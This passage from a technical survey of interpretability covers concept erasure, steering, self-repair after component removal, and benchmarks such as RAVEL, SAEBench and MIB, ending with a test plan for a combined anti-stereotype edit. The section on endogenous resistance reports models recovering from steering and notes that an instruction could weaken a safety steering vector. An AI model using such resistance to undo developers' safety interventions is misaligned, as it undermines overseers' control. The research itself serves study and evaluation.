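Xun then added the probe's weight vector to the activations and measured how much more or less the model favoured the right answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect was no larger than that of random vectors of the same length. In four combinations from early in training, the model favoured the right answer significantly less, and in one combination it favoured it more. With 48 tests, we would expect about one to pass Xun's threshold for a positive effect by chance.

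The models must still have used the variable or something related to it, because their own answers improved a great deal during training. A mean-difference vector might also have worked better than probe weights, as it did in AxBench.

The layer where probes read a concept most accurately can also differ from the layer where removing it does the most damage. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time. When the input included the word BERT had to predict, probes could identify its part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removal did the most damage at layer 11. When the word was masked, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes were accurate only in the last layers.

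These experiments used INLP, which deletes many directions, so the size of the damage is uncertain. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the hidden-word test with LEACE. For one property, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 48.2%, while a random control left it at 56.5%.

Erasure can improve a model's answers. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase negation from BERT, one layer at a time. Erasing it at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but erasing it at some other layers raised accuracy. An improvement also means that the model was using the erased information, but in a way that led to mistakes.

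### Rebuilding a concept from elsewhere

Suppose a prompt begins "My sister is a nurse", and we erase gender only from the activation at "nurse". Later tokens can still get the person's gender from "sister", because attention layers copy information between tokens. Erasing gender at every token would prevent this, but later layers could still use nonlinear traces or related words.

*Amnesic Probing* measured this recovery by removing part of speech at one layer and training new probes on the later ones. When the word was visible, removal at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while removal in the second half of the network lowered it by 17 to 46 points. When the word was hidden, early removal had a more lasting effect. After removal at layer 2, the later probes reached only 33 to 42% accuracy. BERT had probably been recovering the part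 of speech from the visible word, which the edit had not removed.

Information also moves between tokens across layers. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studied how models answer correctly when words in the prompt are missing or wrong. The researchers replaced activations from the damaged prompt with those from the original, one position at a time, and measured the effect on the answer. In a small ten-layer transformer, replacement at a damaged position initially had about 20 times the effect of replacement elsewhere. A few layers later, replacement at undamaged positions had the larger effect, and by the last layers nearly all the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. Larger language models followed the same broad pattern.

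Garg and Beck damaged the text rather than editing concepts, but the timing matters for any edit at a single token, because other tokens may already hold the information if the edit comes too late.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. They paired each image with a copy that lacked one visual cue, such as the water behind a bird. At each layer, they took the activations at the cue's location from the copy and put them into the original. They then calculated how much of the cue's effect this removed:

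(original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue).

For example, suppose the cue raises the score for "waterbird" from 5 to 8. If replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, it removes 90% of the cue's effect. If replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 7.7, it removes 10%.

Once the cue's influence had spread to other parts of the image, replacing the activations at its original location no longer removed its effect. Wang and Lu therefore choose a layer for each image that comes before local replacement stops working. Their result does not rule out that edits at later layers could work if they covered every location.

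### Compensation for a removed part

Later layers can also make up for a missing component. In a model with 7 billion parameters, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output for a different prompt. In one example, replacing layer 18's output made layer 20 contribute much more to the correct answer. The paper also found that some late layers normally reduce the score of the most likely token, but did so less after the edit.

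Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of the network compensates when an individual attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. This self-repair occurred in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Removing a head sometimes raised the score.

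Possibly 30% of the repair came from the transformer rescaling the activation to a standard length before computing its final scores. Removing a head often shortens the activation, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. For example, if removing the head lowers the correct token's score from 10 to 9.5, and the rescaling then multiplies everything by 1.02, the final score is 9.69. The score has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

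The same thing should happen after an erasure that shortens the activation. Rescaling would then strengthen whatever the edit left behind, including any nonlinear traces of the erased concept.

Self-repair makes it harder to show that a model does not use a concept. If the model's answer stays the same after an erasure, the model may never have used the concept, or later layers may have compensated for its loss. We can test for compensation by holding the later components at their original outputs, as Rushing and Nanda did, and seeing whether the answer changes. Both studies removed whole components, so we cannot infer from them how much compensation to expect when an edit removes a single direction.

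### Recovery from steering in mid-answer

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a model can sometimes overcome steering while the steering is still active. They asked five models to explain topics such as how to calculate a probability, and steered them with sparse autoencoder features unrelated to the topic. They set each feature's strength so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

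In one case, when steered towards body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. Across all steered answers, this model restarted in 7.4% and improved its score in 3.8%. The four smaller models recovered this way in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 answers.

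To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. In the matching test with steering, it restarted in only 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of the restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text in its answer can therefore trigger a restart without steering, and steering makes the correction harder.

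Another test was designed to find out why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, and 30.4 when it followed a passage of unsteered, on-topic text. The text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. On-topic context explains about half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track whenever it went off topic raised the share of answers with a successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. A similar instruction could weaken a steering vector that a developer wants to keep, such as one for safety.

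The measured rates may understate resistance, because they include only explicit restarts, not answers that drift back to the question without comment. But the vectors tested were unrelated to the question. A vector for formality does not stop a model from answering, so it may provoke less resistance than these did.

### Activations outside the normal range

Strong edits can produce activations unlike any the later layers have processed. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found that as steering strength rises, its effect levels off and the text becomes much less fluent and more repetitive. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this by assuming that a model becomes less capable as steering moves its activations further from their usual region.

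Even a moderate edit can move activations out of that region if the region is curved. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined a model predicting numbers drawn from a bell curve and found that its activations followed a curved path as the curve's average changed. When a straight steering vector moved the predicted average from 300 to 500, the activations left this path, and the predictions became far more spread out than those for a real bell curve centred on 500.

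In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), Luo, Feng and colleagues try to bring steered activations back to the normal range. They trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from a language model, so that it learned to turn random noise into realistic activations. After steering, they mix the activation with noise in equal parts, and the diffusion model removes the noise in 20 steps. The result is closer to a natural activation but still contains most of the steered concept. In tests of sentiment, personality traits and autoencoder features, this made the text more fluent at the same level of steering.

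If we apply this correction after erasing the gender stereotype from "nurse", it might put the stereotype back, because the correction model is trained to restore natural activations and those include the stereotype. We would need to test for leakage again after the correction, or run the eraser last.

### RAVEL

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test whether an edit can change one attribute of something without changing its others. To test the feature that a method has found for a city's country, for example, we would:

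1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the value of the country feature.
2. Run it on "Paris is in the country of" and replace the feature's value at "Paris" with the one from Tokyo. The model should now answer "Japan".
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French".

The cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score is the share in which another attribute stays the same. The overall score is the average of the two. The table shows this score, as a percentage, for Llama-2-7B.

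| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| R-LACE | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| The same, trained for isolation as well | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Distributed alignment search learns a subspace by making such replacements during training and adjusting the subspace until the model gives the intended answers. An edit that does nothing would score about 50, because it would leave the other attributes unchanged. Sparse autoencoders and R-LACE scored close to that. R-LACE looks for the directions a probe needs, which may not be the ones that control the model's answer.

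Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. Changing a city's country tended to change its language too, while continent and language were easier to separate.

RAVEL changes one attribute at a time, at one token and one layer, so two edits could each score well and still fail when combined. We could extend it by giving Paris the country of Tokyo and the language of Cairo at once, then checking all of Paris's attributes. RAVEL includes the gender of Nobel laureates and the gender bias of occupations, but no entity has both attributes, so we can't use it to test whether editing a stereotype also changes factual gender.

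### SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced two tests of whether a small set of autoencoder features contains all of one concept and little of any other. In one, spurious correlation removal, they train a probe to predict profession on biased data in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the probe learns to use gender as well as profession. They then zero the features most closely linked to gender and test the same probe on balanced data.

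*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes the score as the share of the lost accuracy that the edit recovers. If an unbiased probe is 95% accurate, the biased probe is 60% accurate, and the edit raises the biased probe's accuracy to 81%, the edit recovers 21 of the 35 lost percentage points, so the score is 0.6.

Targeted probe perturbation uses a separate probe for each class, such as nurse, professor and surgeon. It sets the features linked to one class to zero and measures how much each probe's accuracy falls. If accuracy falls by 30 points for the targeted class and by an average of 4 points for the others, the score is the difference, 0.26.

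In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) recommends against using either test to compare autoencoders. When the tests set 500 features to zero, both scores fell as autoencoders received more training. On artificial data with known features, the spurious correlation removal test ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. RAVEL's overall score varied little between repeated runs, but Chanin could not check it against known features because RAVEL needs a real language model.

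These criticisms concern the scores as measures of autoencoder quality. Testing an unchanged, biased probe on balanced data is still a reasonable way to check an eraser. But neither test runs the rest of the model, so they can't detect recovery in later layers. A combined edit could score well and still leave the model's answers as stereotyped as before. The tests also only remove features, so they don't cover steering.

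### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding the parts of a model that perform a task. The benchmark covers arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, school science questions and identifying which person in a sentence receives something. Researchers can submit their methods for scoring on a private test set, so they cannot tune the methods to the answers.

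The part of the benchmark about causal variables tests whether a method can find where the model stores a variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a list. The test replaces the variable's value with its value for another input and checks whether the model's answer changes as expected. Distributed alignment search did best, and autoencoder features did no better than the original coordinates of the activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods.

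The other part concerns circuits, the sets of components and connections that perform a task. The test keeps a proposed circuit and replaces the outputs of everything else with their outputs on a different input. It then measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything replaced and 3 with only the circuit kept, the circuit scores 0.75. Mueller and colleagues calculate this for circuits of many sizes, so a method cannot do well just by choosing a convenient size.

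The circuit test could help detect self-repair. If we found the circuit for choosing pronouns before and after an erasure, new components in the second circuit might be compensating for the edit. But the benchmark has no task about style or stereotypes, and it changes one variable at a time. It also uses only values that occur for real inputs, so a good score is only weak evidence about strong steering.

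### A test plan for one combined edit

Suppose a developer wants a model that ignores gender stereotypes about occupations, uses the gender stated in a text, and writes formally. The stereotype label z is how strongly people associate an occupation with women. The factual label y is the gender given by words such as "waitress" or "my brother". The steering vector v is the mean-difference vector for formality, computed from formal and casual texts with the same content.

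We fit the edits on ordinary text, where stereotypes and factual gender tend to go together. We test them on ordinary text and on a balanced set in which every occupation appears equally often with each gender. We use half of the occupations for fitting, a quarter for choosing layers and strengths, and a quarter for the final test, which also uses new sentence patterns.

**The edits.** Preserving factual gender is a condition on the other two edits, so it has no row of its own. For steering, we meet the condition by replacing v with

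v′ = v − g (r·v) / (r·g),

where g is the mean-difference vector for factual gender and r holds the weights of its readout. Adding v′ leaves the readout unchanged.

| Combination | Edit |
|---|---|
| Erase | LEACE for the stereotype |
| Steer | Add αv |
| Erase and preserve | SPLINCE |
| Preserve and steer | Add αv′ |
| Erase and steer, in both orders | LEACE and αv |
| All three, in both orders | SPLINCE and αv′ |

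We also test the unedited model, an eraser that deletes the same number of random directions, a random steering vector of the same length, and a prompt that asks for all three results. At a single layer, erasing before steering gives the same activations as steering before erasing if the eraser leaves the steering vector unchanged, so we first check whether it does. If the edits are at different layers, we try each edit at the earlier layer and refit the eraser whenever steering comes before it.

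To check whether the stereotype is still readable, we train new linear and nonlinear probes for each combination to predict it from the edited layer and from every later layer. We test the probes on the held-out occupations, overall and separately for men and women.

We test whether the model still uses a concept after an edit by measuring its pronoun choices. The stereotype gap is how much more strongly the model prefers "she" to "he" after "The nurse said that" than after "The mechanic said that". For factual gender, we count how often the model chooses the right pronoun after "My brother, a nurse, said that".

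We then use RAVEL's method to check whether the stereotype recovers. With the eraser running, we take the stereotype component of a later layer's activation for "mechanic" and put it into the activation for "nurse". If this makes the model more likely to output "he", a later layer has rebuilt the stereotype and the model is using it.

The model may drift back to its usual style during an answer, so raters who do not know which edit was active score the formality of the beginning and end of each full answer separately. They also note any restarts. If restarts occurred in 3.8% of answers, we would need 78 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

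**Do the edits interfere?** Suppose the stereotype gap is 2.0 without an edit, 0.3 after erasure and 2.1 after steering. If the effects added up, the gap after both edits would be 0.4. A measured gap of 0.9 would mean the combination leaves 0.5 more of the stereotype than expected. We could then use the later-layer probes to check whether steering has made a nonlinear trace easier to read. We make the same calculation for factual gender and formality. We also count the answers that meet all three requirements, because the averages can all be good even when few answers meet all three.

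We test whether an edit has changed other abilities. Those most at risk are close to the edited concepts, such as choosing grammatical gender in German, recognizing sarcasm and staying polite. We also test mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and refusal of harmful requests. Broad benchmark scores would not be enough to detect such changes, as Kolbeinsson and colleagues found. To check for activations outside the normal range, we measure their lengths and their distances from the nearest natural activations, and compare both with the same measurements in the unedited model.

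The developer should set the largest acceptable loss on each test before seeing any results. If every pair passes but the full combination fails, the developer could lower the steering strength or move one edit to another layer. The developer would then have to rerun all the tests on new occupations, because the old results would have influenced the new design.
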